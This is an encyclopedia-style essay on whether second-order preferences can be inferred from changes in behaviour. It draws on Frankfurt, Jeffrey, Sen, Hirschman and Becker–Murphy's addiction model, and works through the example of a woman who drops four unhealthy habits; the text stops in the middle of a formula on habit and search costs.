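# Inferring second-order preferences from changes in behaviour

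## First-order and second-order preferences

A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. For example, a smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining but wish she preferred abstaining. Her preference for smoking is first-order, and her wish to prefer abstaining is second-order. Philosophers and economists worked on the idea in the 1970s, partly because the standard model of choice gives each person a single ranking of options and does not represent what the person thinks of that ranking.

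Second-order preferences are hard to infer from behaviour because a person's choices show at best how she ranks the options in front of her, and those options rarely include her own preferences. Any behavioural evidence for a second-order preference therefore has to be indirect. Changes in behaviour are among the more suggestive signs, especially when several new habits point to the same second-order preference.

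### Preferences and rankings of preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is an evaluation because it concerns value rather than matters of fact, and subjective because it belongs to somebody. It is comparative because it relates two things, whereas a desire can have a single object. Theorists write X ≻ Y for "X is preferred to Y". They usually assume that preferences are complete, so that a person can compare any two options, and transitive, so that if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z. Actual people's preferences often violate both assumptions.

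Take two options, smoking (s) and abstaining (a). A person may have the ranking s ≻ a or the ranking a ≻ s, and either one is a first-order preference, since it ranks things she can do. A second-order preference ranks the rankings. Writing ≻₂ for this higher comparison,

(a ≻ s) ≻₂ (s ≻ a)

describes somebody who would rather prefer abstaining. The formula leaves open which first-order ranking she actually has. If she has a ≻ s, she is content with herself; if she has s ≻ a, she is the reluctant smoker. Three options already admit six strict rankings, and a complete second-order preference would put all six in order. Few people can have anything so elaborate. "I'd rather not like cigarettes so much" compares two or three of the possibilities and is silent on the rest.

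A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from the options a person picks from given sets, called menus. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, described the procedure with some impatience. If you choose x and reject y, the theorist declares that you have revealed a preference for x over y, then defines your utility as a number that is higher for whatever you "prefer". As long as your choices are consistent, you will appear to maximise your own utility, whether you are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant.

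The obvious alternative is to ask people what they prefer. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that these stated preferences have weaknesses too, because people may not answer honestly and the wording of a question can shift the answer.

### Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Sen

In his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used second-order desires to say what a person is. He gave several ordinary words technical senses, which Sider sets out in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. Someone's will is her effective desire, the one that produces action. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is the more specific desire for a certain desire to be one's will. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton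 may have conflicting desires and may reason very well about how to satisfy them, but he does not care which of them he acts on. Frankfurt counted animals and small children as wantons, and he thought an adult could be one too.

Harry Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who both crave the drug and also have some desire to abstain. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does, so when he gives in to the craving, he acts against his own second-order preference. The wanton addict does not care which desire prevails. Both may take the same dose on a given evening, and an observer who saw only that could not tell them apart.

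Frankfurt wrote about desires. Richard Jeffrey, a decision theorist, moved the idea into the language of preference in a 1974 paper, *Preference among Preferences*, which he later reprinted with revisions in the second edition of Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*. In his theory the things a person ranks are propositions. "She smokes" is a proposition, and so is "she prefers smoking to abstaining", so one preference can stand inside another with no new machinery. His case is a reluctant smoker. With S for "she smokes", two statements are true of her:

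S pref not-S

(not-S pref S) pref (S pref not-S)

They do not contradict each other, because they compare different pairs of propositions.

It may still seem odd that someone who ranks smoking above abstaining should want a preference that would lead her to abstain. Some invented numbers help. Suppose she values abstaining without a craving at 10, smoking with a craving at 6, and abstaining with a craving at 3. In Jeffrey's theory the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways in which it might come true, weighted by their probabilities. She is nearly sure that she has the craving, so smoking is worth about 6 to her and abstaining not much more than 3, and she smokes. But if she preferred abstaining, she would abstain with no craving to fight, and that is worth 10. Both of the smoker's preferences come out of one coherent set of values. (The same numbers also invite the thought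 that she has only a first-order ranking of richly described outcomes, in which case the second-order preference might be redundant.)

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen objected that economists expect a single ranking to represent a person's choices, her welfare and her view of what ought to happen. The commentary *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that the economist John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one ethical and one subjective, but that this left it unclear what she should do when they disagree. Sen therefore proposed ranking the rankings themselves and expressing moral judgments in that form.

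His example is the remark "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more". According to the commentary, the speaker would rather have a preference for the vegetarian dish over the lamb than the opposite preference, and this can affect behaviour, since the speaker may order the vegetarian dish while still liking lamb better. But wishing to like vegetarian food more is not a direct reason to eat it tonight, unless eating it is a way of acquiring the taste. A diner who orders it on principle may just have a first-order preference among dinners that takes principle into account.

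Sen had a name for acting on principle against one's own welfare: "commitment". Someone whom the knowledge of torture makes ill, and who acts to stop it, acts from sympathy. Someone who feels no worse for the knowledge, but thinks torture wrong and is ready to act, shows commitment. (Economists who study self-control use the same word for something else, a present step that removes or penalises options one expects to be tempted by later.)

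Sen also wrote that "the mere observation of actual choices" cannot show how much commitment matters in behaviour, and that the inquiry needs other sources, including introspection and discussion. If the same is true of second-order preferences in general, no record of someone's habits, however long, will by itself settle whether she has one.

### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

"I wish I didn't want cigarettes" can express at least four attitudes. The speaker may want to have a different preference. She may want one of her existing preferences to determine what she does. She may judge that abstaining is the better option. Or she may expect that she would be better off with different preferences. An ordinary reluctant smoker is likely to have all four attitudes, which is why writers conflate them, but each can occur without the others.

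Frankfurt distinguished having a desire from being moved by it. He imagined a physician who treats addicts and believes he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, so he has a second-order desire with no matching volition. The unwilling addict, by contrast, already wants to abstain, and he wants to act on that desire.

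Franklin and colleagues use a single term for both attitudes. They introduce second-order preferences as preferences over which of one's conflicting preferences should win out, which is close to Frankfurt's volition. But one of their examples, people with sexist or racist instincts that they desire not to have, also fits the desire to be free of a preference, since someone who has never acted on such an instinct may still want to be rid of it.

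Judging an option better is an attitude to the option, not to the desire for it. A smoker can be convinced that abstaining is better yet have no view about her taste for tobacco. Conversely, Frankfurt noted that a second-order volition need not express a moral stance, and a person might side with one of her desires on a whim, without judging its object better.

People do not always want a preference that they expect would make them better off. A musician may be fairly sure that she would be happier if she cared less about music, yet be appalled at the prospect. Conversely, Franklin and colleagues observe that people can want to be a specific sort of person even if it makes them worse off.

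These distinctions limit what an observer can infer. A smoker might read a leaflet about lung cancer, become convinced that abstaining is better, and stop the same week without ever having had an attitude towards her own preferences. Her behaviour would look the same as that of a smoker who had long wanted to be free of the craving and finally was.

### Is a preference a pattern in choices or a state of mind?

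Whether a second-order preference exists depends on what a preference is, which economists and philosophers have disagreed about for most of a century. Earlier economists explained choices by the pursuit of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, and argued that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without referring to mental states at all.

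Accounts differ on whether economists still define preference in terms of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson, and a psychological reading of preference now seems to dominate. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, finds that leading textbooks of microeconomics and game theory still officially adopt the choice-based reading. Both accounts can be right if economists define preference in terms of choice but treat it as a mental state in their work. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, the best-known defender of the mental reading, thinks they do.

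For Hausman a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation. "Total" means that it takes in everything the person finds relevant to the choice, moral scruples included, so that preferences, beliefs and constraints together determine what she does. It need not be well informed or carefully considered. He has several arguments against defining preference by choice:

- People choose in the light of what they believe. Someone who would rather have x may take y because she wrongly thinks that x has run out, so an observer who knows nothing of her beliefs cannot read her preference off her choice.
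- People have preferences among things they never get to choose between. A player in a game cares which outcome her opponent will bring about, and the theory of games needs those preferences to explain her own move.
- If "she prefers x" only reports that she picks x, it cannot explain why she picked it.

Clarke defends a version of the choice-based reading that avoids some of these problems. His example is Eve, who faces four menus: lobster or steak, steak or salad, lobster or salad, and all three dishes together. She would choose lobster whenever it is on offer and steak otherwise. We would naturally infer that she prefers lobster to steak and steak to salad. Clarke defines a matching technical term: Eve weakly "T-prefers" x to y if, in at least one circumstance, she would choose to receive x for certain when y was also on the menu. The definition covers hypothetical choices as well as actual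 ones, provided that the circumstances are not too far-fetched. On his proposal, an economist who accepts a model in which Eve prefers lobster believes only that her choices would follow such a pattern, and uses "prefers" as shorthand for it. Similarly, a physicist can use a model with a frictionless plane and believe only that the friction is negligible.

Clarke's proposal is more modest than Samuelson's. He agrees with most philosophers that preferences in the everyday sense are more than patterns of choice, and he reports the common view that they cause those patterns. He rejects the ideas that economists can observe choices without any background theory and that only choices count as evidence. His claim is about what economists use their models to assert, and it is compatible with Eve having a mind that prefers lobster.

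On the mental reading, a person has a second-order preference if she has the evaluation, whatever she does. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has one even if he gives in every day for the rest of his life. A person's choices are evidence of her second-order preferences, but weak evidence unless the observer also knows what she believes. For example, a smoker who wants to lose her craving will not visit a clinic she thinks is useless.

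Because preferences in Hausman's sense are total rankings, a smoker who knowingly lights up when she could abstain prefers smoking at that moment, even if she regrets it. Her second-order preference might then concern the total ranking, if she wishes she preferred abstaining, or one factor in it, if she wishes only that she enjoyed tobacco less. Sen's would-be vegetarian seems to be complaining about one such factor, taste.

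Clarke discusses dishes, not desires, but his definition carries over if a menu can include preferences as options. Suppose a pill could remove the taste for tobacco. A smoker who would take it at least weakly T-prefers being someone who would rather abstain, and on the choice-pattern view there is no further fact for the model to capture. This gives the question a definite answer, but hardly any real menu contains such a pill, so the pattern consists almost entirely of choices that nobody will ever see. Taking the pill would also lead to healthier lungs, and a smoker who took it for that reason would satisfy the definition without caring at all what she prefers.

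The mental reading is more useful than the choice-pattern view for interpreting another person's life. When people say that someone changed because she wanted to be different, they are offering a cause, and a summary of her choices can't be a cause of them. But one requirement of the choice-pattern view is worth keeping, which is that anyone who attributes a second-order preference to a person should be able to say what she would do differently without it.

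### Four habits out of six

Ruth smokes, drinks most evenings, eats badly, goes to bed late, doesn't exercise and spends her evenings in front of a screen. A year later she has quit smoking and nearly quit drinking, and she goes to bed by eleven and runs three times a week. She still eats badly and spends her evenings in front of a screen. A neighbour has seen all this but has never talked to her about it. What can he conclude beyond the fact that her habits have changed?

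The neighbour cannot infer much using revealed preference theory. Sen noted that when someone chooses x over y and later does the opposite, the theorist must conclude either that the person is inconsistent or that their preferences are changing, and that the passage of time makes the two hard to tell apart. If the neighbour rules out inconsistency and assumes that Ruth's options and beliefs have stayed the same, he can cautiously infer that four of her first-order preferences have changed. For example, she now prefers running to sitting still and an early night to a late one.

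The bolder conclusion is that Ruth wanted to become a person with healthier preferences, and that this wish came before the four changes and helped cause them. It would connect changes that otherwise look like separate events, and the economist Albert Hirschman argued that second-order preferences show themselves through changes in what people choose. But the neighbour has seen only outward signs, such as Ruth in running shoes and, through the window, the light of the screen until eleven most nights.

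## Why a change in behaviour counts as evidence

In *Against Parsimony*, Hirschman (1984) argued that an observer can be certain that second-order preferences exist only when people change what they choose. On his view, Ruth's neighbour is at least looking at the right kind of evidence. The argument was part of a broader complaint that economists had made their picture of human beings too simple. Hirschman had already relied on second-order preferences two years earlier in *Shifting Involvements*, a book about why people in Western countries seemed to turn from private life to politics in the 1960s and back in the 1970s.

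Michael McPherson, discussing the book in Partisan Review (1984), explained why those swings are puzzling. If people had a single, fixed set of preferences, their interest in politics should hold steady, or adjust gradually as its benefits and drawbacks changed. But the shifts were large and abrupt. Part of Hirschman's explanation was that people judge their own preferences and need some justification for the way they live.

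### The argument from two extreme cases

Hirschman's argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that a person's first-order and second-order preferences always agree. She is then at peace with everything she chooses, and her second-order preferences are only a shadow of her first-order ones, with no independent existence.
2. Suppose instead that they always conflict, so that she never acts as she would like to be inclined to act. Her second-order preferences then have no effect, and one may doubt that she has them.
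3. Only changes in her actual choices, therefore, can make it certain that she has second-order preferences.

Each step of the argument is overstated, though it appeals to economists because it lets them accept second-order preferences while still relying on choices as evidence.

Consider again the musician who would be appalled to care less about music. She prefers music to other pursuits and approves of that preference, so there is no conflict. Now suppose her doctor offers her a migraine drug that tends to dull people's interest in music, and she refuses it and puts up with the headaches. Another musician, just as keen but indifferent to whether she stays that way, takes the drug. Nobody could have told the two women apart by their choices before the doctor made the offer, yet one of them had a second-order preference all along. (The refusal is not conclusive, since she might simply want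 many more years of playing.)

McPherson describes a similar case, in which a political activist enjoys the pace of the work, the friendships and perhaps the attention, and also believes that politics is a good way to live. When the work becomes tedious and he stops trusting his friends, the thought that he ought to want to do politics keeps him going for a while. Here his second-order preference prevents a change in his behaviour. An observer who knew that he no longer enjoyed the work could count his persistence as evidence of that preference, even though his choices are the same as before. Hirschman's first step therefore holds only in a weaker form. Ordinary choices give an observer no sign of the second-order preference as long as the two orders of preference agree and nothing threatens that agreement.

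The second step overlooks permanent conflicts in which a second-order preference limits a behaviour without stopping it. A woman who wishes she didn't want cigarettes might smoke ten a day for thirty years when she would otherwise have smoked twenty. Her behaviour never changes, even though her preferences conflict the whole time and her second-order preference halves the number she smokes. To the neighbour, she looks exactly like a contented light smoker. Failed attempts to quit would help him tell the difference, and talking to her might too.

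Hirschman had a less sympathetic description of permanent conflict. *Disappointment and Public action* (Bianchi, 2015) quotes him comparing it to a "tie-in purchase", in which the consumer insists on acquiring unhappiness, regret and guilt along with the thing she prefers. A smoker would presumably take the cigarette without the guilt if she could, so the guilt is a drawback and not something she is buying. An economist who took the comparison literally and treated "a cigarette with guilt" as the option she chooses would overlook the conflict. It would be more informative to know whether she would rather be rid of the guilt or the craving. If it is the craving, she may well have the second-order preference that Hirschman doubted.

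There is also a gap in the logic. Ruling out permanent agreement and permanent conflict leaves everyone whose preferences agree in some respects or at some times and conflict in others. This need not involve any change at all, because someone can approve of her taste in food and regret her taste for tobacco all her life. Even when the relation between the two orders does change, her choices may stay the same, as these cases show:

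| What happens | Before | After | Her behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reluctant smoker comes to prefer abstaining, as she had wished | Conflict | Agreement | Stops smoking |
| A reluctant smoker gives up the wish and makes her peace with smoking | Conflict | Agreement | Still smokes |
| A contented smoker loses the taste for tobacco and comes to approve of abstaining | Agreement | Agreement | Stops smoking |
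| A contented smoker comes to disapprove of her taste for tobacco | Agreement | Conflict | Still smokes |
| A contented non-smoker acquires a taste for tobacco that she dislikes | Agreement | Conflict | Starts smoking |

Behaviour changes in three of these cases, but a second-order preference is responsible for the change only when the reluctant smoker gets her wish.

A change in choice therefore cannot prove that a person has a second-order preference, but it is evidence for one if the change is more probable with the preference than without it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of smokers who wish to be free of their craving quit in a given year, compared with 4 per cent of smokers who have no such wish. A smoker with the wish is then two and a half times as likely to quit as one without it. An observer who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a particular smoker had the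 wish should raise that to about 71 per cent if she quits.

The same numbers partly support Hirschman's suspicion of permanent conflict. A year without quitting is slightly less probable for a smoker who has the wish (90 per cent) than for one who lacks it (96 per cent), so it is weak evidence against the wish. If each year were independent of the others, thirty such years would lower the observer's probability that the smoker has the wish from 50 to about 13 per cent. The doubt should probably grow more slowly, because real years are not independent. A smoker who has failed for ten years is probably less likely than average to quit in the eleventh. Either way, the evidence is a matter of degree, and what the smoker tells a friend could outweigh it.

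### Reflective change and drifting tastes

Many changes in what people choose have nothing to do with second-order preferences. An office worker who has drunk tea for years may switch to coffee because the new office has a good machine, without thinking about it. Hirschman distinguished two kinds of preference change. In a reflective change, the person first forms a second-order preference that conflicts with the first-order preference she has been acting on. In an unreflective change, she does not. He called unreflective changes "wanton", a word Frankfurt had used for creatures. Because Hirschman applied the word to changes, even a person with firm views about what sort of parent to be can make a wanton change from apples to pears.

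He thought economists had concentrated on wanton changes, which tend to be minor and haphazard or the result of advertising, and had described reflective changes as if they were wanton. His example was Gary Becker's 1957 study, which attributed employers' discriminatory hiring to a "taste for discrimination", as though refusing to hire people of another race were like preferring pears.

McPherson makes a similar complaint about the usual economic model, in which a taste for honesty is on a par with a taste for peanut butter. He argues that if a person's ideals are just some of her preferences, she can't fall short of them by giving in to her preferences, and it makes no sense for her to try to bring her preferences into line with her ideals.

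Hirschman marked the difference by separating tastes from values. He took the Latin proverb that there is no disputing about tastes almost as a definition of taste. Once someone argues about a preference, with other people or with herself, it becomes a value. A reflective change usually follows a good deal of internal argument, so he regarded it as typically a change in values.

Hirschman held that a change in prices alone cannot bring about a reflective change, whereas Gary Becker and George Stigler explained changes in behaviour by changes in prices rather than changes in tastes. If the tax on cigarettes doubles and a smoker cuts down the same month, the higher price is enough to explain what she did. An observer would need some further reason to think her values had changed.

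However, whether people argue about a preference is a poor test of whether it is a value. People argue about films and wine for pleasure, while someone raised to be honest may never have debated honesty with anyone, even herself. Bianchi accepts that values matter to choice but thinks Hirschman separated them too sharply from tastes. If first-order preferences are simple tastes beyond dispute, it is hard to see how a person ever comes to question them. When inferring second-order preferences, it is safer to ask what preceded the change and what caused it than whether the preference is a value or a taste.

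### What an attribution requires

Hirschman's definition of reflective change requires only that a conflicting second-order preference came before the change. In *Shifting Involvements* he gave a fuller account of how such changes happen. Consumers expect their purchases to make them happy. Durable goods such as refrigerators and cars are especially likely to disappoint them, because the pleasure of acquiring them fades into mere comfort while the goods stay around. According to Jon Elster's summary in the London Review of Books, the disappointment first changes what people think of the consumer's way of life, and they come to prefer public life to consumption only later, after some event triggers the shift.

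Hirschman wanted both the earlier change of mind and the event in the explanation. If events alone explained the important turns in people's lives, people would be playthings, and if their own changes of mind explained everything, they would be nobler and more self-determined than they are. This suggests three conditions for attributing a change to a second-order preference:

- The person had the second-order preference before the change.
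- It favoured the first-order preference that she came to have.
- It helped to cause the change.

The timing requirement matters because people also learn to approve of what they already do. A woman who can no longer stand wine after an illness may come to take pride in her sobriety, and so acquire a second-order preference that played no part in her giving up wine. This could easily happen in McPherson's account of Hirschman's consumer, where the disappointed consumer becomes ready for new preferences and also for a new second-order preference that confirms them. Someone who met him a year later could not tell which had come first from how well they fit together.

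The direction of a change matters because dissatisfaction alone does not indicate which change a person wanted. A man who wishes he cared more about his work, and who then becomes a passionate angler, had a second-order preference before he changed, but not one for angling. Bianchi raises this difficulty for Hirschman's whole account, arguing that people can learn from disappointment what to abandon but not what to take up instead. A consumer tired of shopping could just as well learn the cello as join a political party.

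A person's desires can change in the way she wanted without her second-order preference having caused the change. Suppose a smoker has wished for years to be free of her craving, then catches pneumonia and afterwards finds that tobacco disgusts her. She has what she wanted, but she would have lost the taste anyway. Now suppose two smokers lose the same friend to lung cancer, and only one of them had ever wished to be free of the craving. She quits and the other carries on. Her friend's death explains why she quit that month, and her long-standing wish may explain why she quit after the death when the other smoker didn't.

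A second-order preference can help cause a change that a person never decided to make, by making her readier to respond when something happens to her. Some reflective changes are chosen, however. A writer in the New York Review of Books summarises *Against Parsimony* as arguing that people sometimes choose to change their own preferences, and gives efforts to quit smoking as an example.

### The three conditions and Ruth

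Direction is the easiest of the three conditions to check in Ruth's case. Her four new habits are all healthier than the old ones, so a wish for healthier preferences would have favoured them all. But the neighbour chose that description after seeing what she did, and others would fit too. A wish to care more about being fresh for work would also favour drinking less and going to bed by eleven, and arguably running and quitting smoking. Her diet and her evenings in front of the screen are some evidence against a wish to be healthier in every respect, although a person may change some of her preferences and fail to change others.

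The neighbour has seen only her habits, so he has no evidence about timing. Evidence from before the year began would help, such as a remark to a friend that she was sick of living like this, or a pair of running shoes she bought and never wore.

An observer also has to check the timing of each change separately. Suppose a doctor frightened Ruth out of smoking in January. By March she felt so much better that she began to wish she were a person who liked looking after herself, and over the spring she took up running, cut down on drinking and started going to bed earlier. Her second-order preference could have helped cause those three changes, but it couldn't have made her quit smoking, because she didn't have it in January.

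To judge whether Ruth's wish caused the change, the neighbour would need some idea of what she would have done without it. If her brother received the same warning from the same doctor, had never minded being a smoker, and still smokes, that is weak evidence that her wish made the difference. It is weak because siblings differ in many other ways.

The neighbour has more reason to believe the wish exists than he had a year ago, as long as changes like these are more common among people who have such a wish than among people who don't. He can't yet conclude that the wish came before the changes or helped cause them.

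### Later assessments and the experiments

Elster admired much of Hirschman's earlier work, but he wrote in the London Review of Books that Hirschman's treatment of second-order change had not given him much insight, and he thought it telling that the chapter contained so few empirical examples. He also noticed that the theory did not match the cycle it was meant to explain. Hirschman said he was describing people who get what they thought they wanted and discover that they really want something else. People who learn in this way should eventually settle on something, whereas people who cycle between private and public life are more like someone who prefers Paris when in London and London when in Paris.

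Elster's comparison also creates a problem for attribution. If a conflicting second-order preference has to precede every turn of the cycle, people's second-order preferences must also alternate, and a theorist could posit a new one for each change in behaviour. Independent evidence about timing is the main protection against this.

Bianchi looks for causes of change other than disappointment. She draws on the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who had used the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's experiments on what people find pleasant. Berlyne linked pleasure to novelty, surprise, complexity and uncertainty, which all involve a mismatch between what someone knows or expects and what she experiences. Too much mismatch is unsettling and too little is boring. Some activities keep producing it, and people pursue them out of interest, not to escape an earlier discontent. In *Shifting Values*, the published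 version of her paper, Bianchi (2016) again argues that such mismatches can change what people choose. If she is right, Ruth might have tried running out of curiosity and kept at it because it absorbed her. Her preferences would then have changed a great deal without her first wanting them to.

Shaun Hargreaves Heap (2016) is more favourable. In *“Good and Bad” (not “Good or Bad”)*, he concludes that the growing experimental evidence on individual behaviour broadly supports many of Hirschman's complications. In particular, he reports evidence that preferences change under "reflection". But a person can reflect on her options, working out what each would lead to, or on her own preferences. Hirschman's reflective changes require the second kind of reflection, and evidence that thinking changes choices is not enough to show that it took place.

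A later experiment, reported in *Please Take a Minute* (Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the difference. Participants played twenty short games in which they could give up $1 so that another participant received between $0 and $10. Ten were dictator games, in which one person alone decides, and ten were prisoner's dilemmas, in which both players face the same decision. Participants had sixty seconds for each game and could change their answer at any point. In the game that counted for payment, the researchers picked one of the sixty seconds at random and carried out the choice entered at that moment. If there was no choice yet, neither player earned anything. This gave participants a reason to enter their first instinct immediately and to revise it as soon as they changed their minds.

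Most participants revised at least some of their answers. On average, they became less generous over the minute when giving was inefficient (the other person would receive little for each dollar given up) and more generous when it was efficient. Further treatments showed that the first answers were not merely random. Earlier research had produced conflicting results on whether people are more generous when they decide quickly. Kessler and colleagues added evidence of the same people changing their answers systematically within a minute.

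This is good evidence that deliberation changes what people choose, which makes it harder to infer a person's preferences from her first answer. It is much weaker evidence for Hirschman's claim, which the researchers did not set out to test. A participant might decide to give her dollar because she notices it would become ten for somebody else, without having any opinion about how generous she would like to be. Even a change in choices may not show a change in preferences. The 2023 draft was subtitled "How Prosocial Preferences Change with Deliberation", but Kessler and colleagues replaced "Preferences" with "Choices" in the supplement to a later version.

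Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change*, calls preference change a "blind spot" that economists have largely ignored, even though it makes explanation and policy advice harder. In an experiment closer to Hirschman's claim, researchers would first ask participants how generous they wished they were inclined to be, then check whether a minute's thought moved their choices towards that answer. They would also need a second group that was not asked, since the question itself might change people's choices.

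## Other explanations of the same change

Before inferring that Ruth has a second-order preference, her neighbour needs to know what else could have changed four of her six habits within a year. Economists and psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, most of which do not require her to have any attitude to her own preferences. More than one may have changed her habits, and some could operate alongside a second-order preference.

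### Prices, income and beliefs

Ruth's circumstances may have changed while her preferences stayed the same. A higher tax on cigarettes and alcohol would make two of her old habits more expensive. A job that starts at seven would make late nights harder, and a running track near her home would make exercise easier. Together, these could explain all four changes, but the neighbour would need a separate cause for nearly every habit.

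A promotion alone might explain more of the change. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) points out that heavy drinking on the job reduces the productivity of an airline pilot or a doctor more than that of a janitor. If Ruth's new work suffers badly when she is tired or hung over, she has a reason to drink less and sleep more, even though she can now afford more wine.

A change in beliefs could affect still more of her habits. A diagnosis of early heart disease would lead her to expect more harm from smoking, drinking and inactivity, even if she valued her health no more than before. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that, eleven years after the Surgeon General's first report in 1964, news about smoking had reduced the number of cigarettes Americans smoked per head by 34 per cent, and tar and nicotine per head by 45 per cent. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by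 over a third between 1964 and 1975, although the harm to them lay decades ahead.

These figures are good evidence that many smokers take distant consequences into account. But we can't tell from the totals which readers of the 1964 report only revised their estimate of the harm from smoking and which first came to wish that they didn't want cigarettes.

A retraction of the diagnosis would help tell these explanations apart. Suppose the hospital phones Ruth in June to say that it mixed up two patients' scans. Her old habits should start to return if the diagnosis was her only reason for changing, but if she wanted to have different preferences, she still has a reason to carry on. Her diet is also informative, because a heart patient would normally try to eat better, and Ruth hasn't.

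### Stable tastes and a stock of past consumption

The test is imperfect because Ruth may no longer crave cigarettes after five months without them, whatever the hospital tells her. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) uses such effects of past consumption to argue that economists can treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. Hirschman opposed the paper's price-based explanations.

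To make this plausible, they broadened the idea of a price. In their theory, people combine market goods with time and skill to produce the things they actually enjoy, such as the appreciation of music. If an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener four, a unit takes the beginner sixty minutes and the experienced listener fifteen. The "shadow price" of a unit is the time and goods needed to produce it. People who hear more good music come to want more of it because the shadow price of appreciation has fallen, while their taste for appreciation has stayed the same. Running might work the same way, since the first month is miserable and the sixth much less so.

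Heroin has the opposite effect. Each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses will produce, so the shadow price of euphoria rises. If the user's demand for euphoria is not very sensitive to this shadow price, she takes increasing amounts of heroin even as she gets less euphoria from it.

Becker and Murphy turned this idea into a general model of addiction. At time t, a smoker's utility is

u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]

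where c(t) is her smoking, y(t) is her consumption of everything else, and S(t) is a stock built up by past smoking. The stock changes according to

dS/dt = c(t) − δS(t) − h[D(t)]

Smoking adds to the stock S, and a fraction δ of the stock wears off in each unit of time. D(t) is what she spends to reduce it faster. She chooses the plan that maximizes her lifetime utility within her budget, discounting the future at a rate σ. Her choices change because S changes, even though the function u stays the same.

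A larger stock makes a given amount of smoking less satisfying, which is tolerance. It can also make one more cigarette more worthwhile, which pushes consumption up. A forward-looking smoker sets this against the future damage. On balance, past smoking raises present smoking when

(σ + 2δ)α_cs > −α_ss

Here α_cs measures how much a larger stock adds to the benefit of another cigarette, and −α_ss measures how quickly the harm from adding to the stock rises as the stock grows. Economists call this condition "adjacent complementarity", and Becker and Murphy use it to define a potential addiction. The condition is easier to meet when the smoker is impatient (a high σ) and so gives future damage less weight, or when the stock wears off quickly (a high δ) and so the damage doesn't last as long.

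When the effect is strong enough, small differences in the stock grow. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half the stock wears off each period and that the smoker's best plan is to smoke 0.7S − 4 cigarettes a day. With a stock of 20 she smokes 10, which replaces the 10 that wear off. With a stock of 22 she smokes 11.4 while 11 wear off, so the stock grows and she smokes more next time. With a stock of 18 she smokes 8.6 while 9 wear off, so the stock shrinks and she gradually gives up. So two people with identical tastes can end up as a heavy smoker and a non-smoker because one of them had a stressful year.

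With a still stronger effect, the best plan changes abruptly at a certain level of the stock. Just above that level, the smoker expects to smoke heavily in future, which makes it worthwhile to smoke now, while just below it she expects to stop soon and so has little reason to smoke today. A modest price rise or a quiet month can therefore lead her to quit outright. Becker and Murphy conclude that people end strong addictions only by quitting "cold turkey", and that weakness of will isn't needed to explain this. If they are right, the neighbour should infer nothing from how abruptly Ruth quit.

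The simultaneous change in four habits is harder to explain with the model, because each habit has its own stock. One possible common cause is stress. Becker and Murphy argue that divorce, unemployment and similar events increase the demand for addictive goods, so the end of a stressful period might reduce Ruth's smoking and drinking. But they also report that stress often leads people to take up jogging, so relief from stress is a poor explanation of her running.

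Greater patience is a better explanation. In the model, a lower σ reduces demand for harmful goods and increases demand for beneficial ones, so drug addicts should tend to be present-oriented and joggers future-oriented. If Ruth had simply become more patient, she would smoke less, drink less and run more without having any opinion about her preferences. But a change in σ is a change in preference, which the theory was designed to avoid. Becker and Murphy avoid this problem for people who don't discount the future as such. For them, one divided by the number of years they have left acts roughly as a discount rate, so the rate is 5 per cent for someone with twenty years to live and 2.5 per cent for someone with forty. Ruth might therefore act more patiently after learning that she had not inherited a disease she feared, but the explanation would then again be a change in belief.

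The model predicts that if the government announces a cigarette tax for next year, smokers will cut down now, because smoking less in future makes smoking today less worthwhile. Smokers who ignored the future would wait for the tax. The model also predicts that a permanent price rise will reduce smoking more than a temporary one, and that the effect will grow over time. Becker, Grossman and Murphy, in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested these predictions on cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985. They found that a permanent 10 per cent price rise reduced consumption by 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run.

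Statewide sales figures cannot show what individual smokers thought of their cravings, and a smoker who wished to be free of them would also have a stock of past smoking. When prices have changed, the results are more useful for explaining why someone quit. If Ruth quit in a year when cigarette prices stayed the same and nobody expected a tax rise, the neighbour needs another explanation of why she quit then.

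The term D(t) in the model challenges second-order preferences more directly. Suppose Ruth pays for a course that weakens her craving. In the model, she is spending money to reduce S because a smaller stock will leave her better off later, so her choice need not reflect a preference about her preferences. Becker and Murphy take the same view of smokers who say they want to quit but can't. They compare these smokers to single people who say they want to marry but can't, and expect both groups to act once they find a way to make the benefits exceed the costs.

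Elster objects that this framework does not fit many addicts' ambivalence or their wish for more self-control. The model also leaves out anyone who cares about a preference for its own sake. The musician who refused the migraine drug might have done so even if she expected to enjoy life more without her love of music. Someone who would pay to lose a craving that did her no harm would be a similar counterexample. For an ordinary smoker, who would be healthier and richer without the craving, the two accounts are much harder to tell apart.

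### Habit without deliberation

Some habits form and disappear without any plan. Stigler and Becker explain part of this by the cost of making decisions. In their example, a consumer who buys the same thing repeatedly can look for the best price every time or keep using the supplier she found last time. If a search costs C, the price she finds is p, and that price gets worse by a fraction a with each purchase, the cheapest policy is to search again after about

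r = √(2C / ap)

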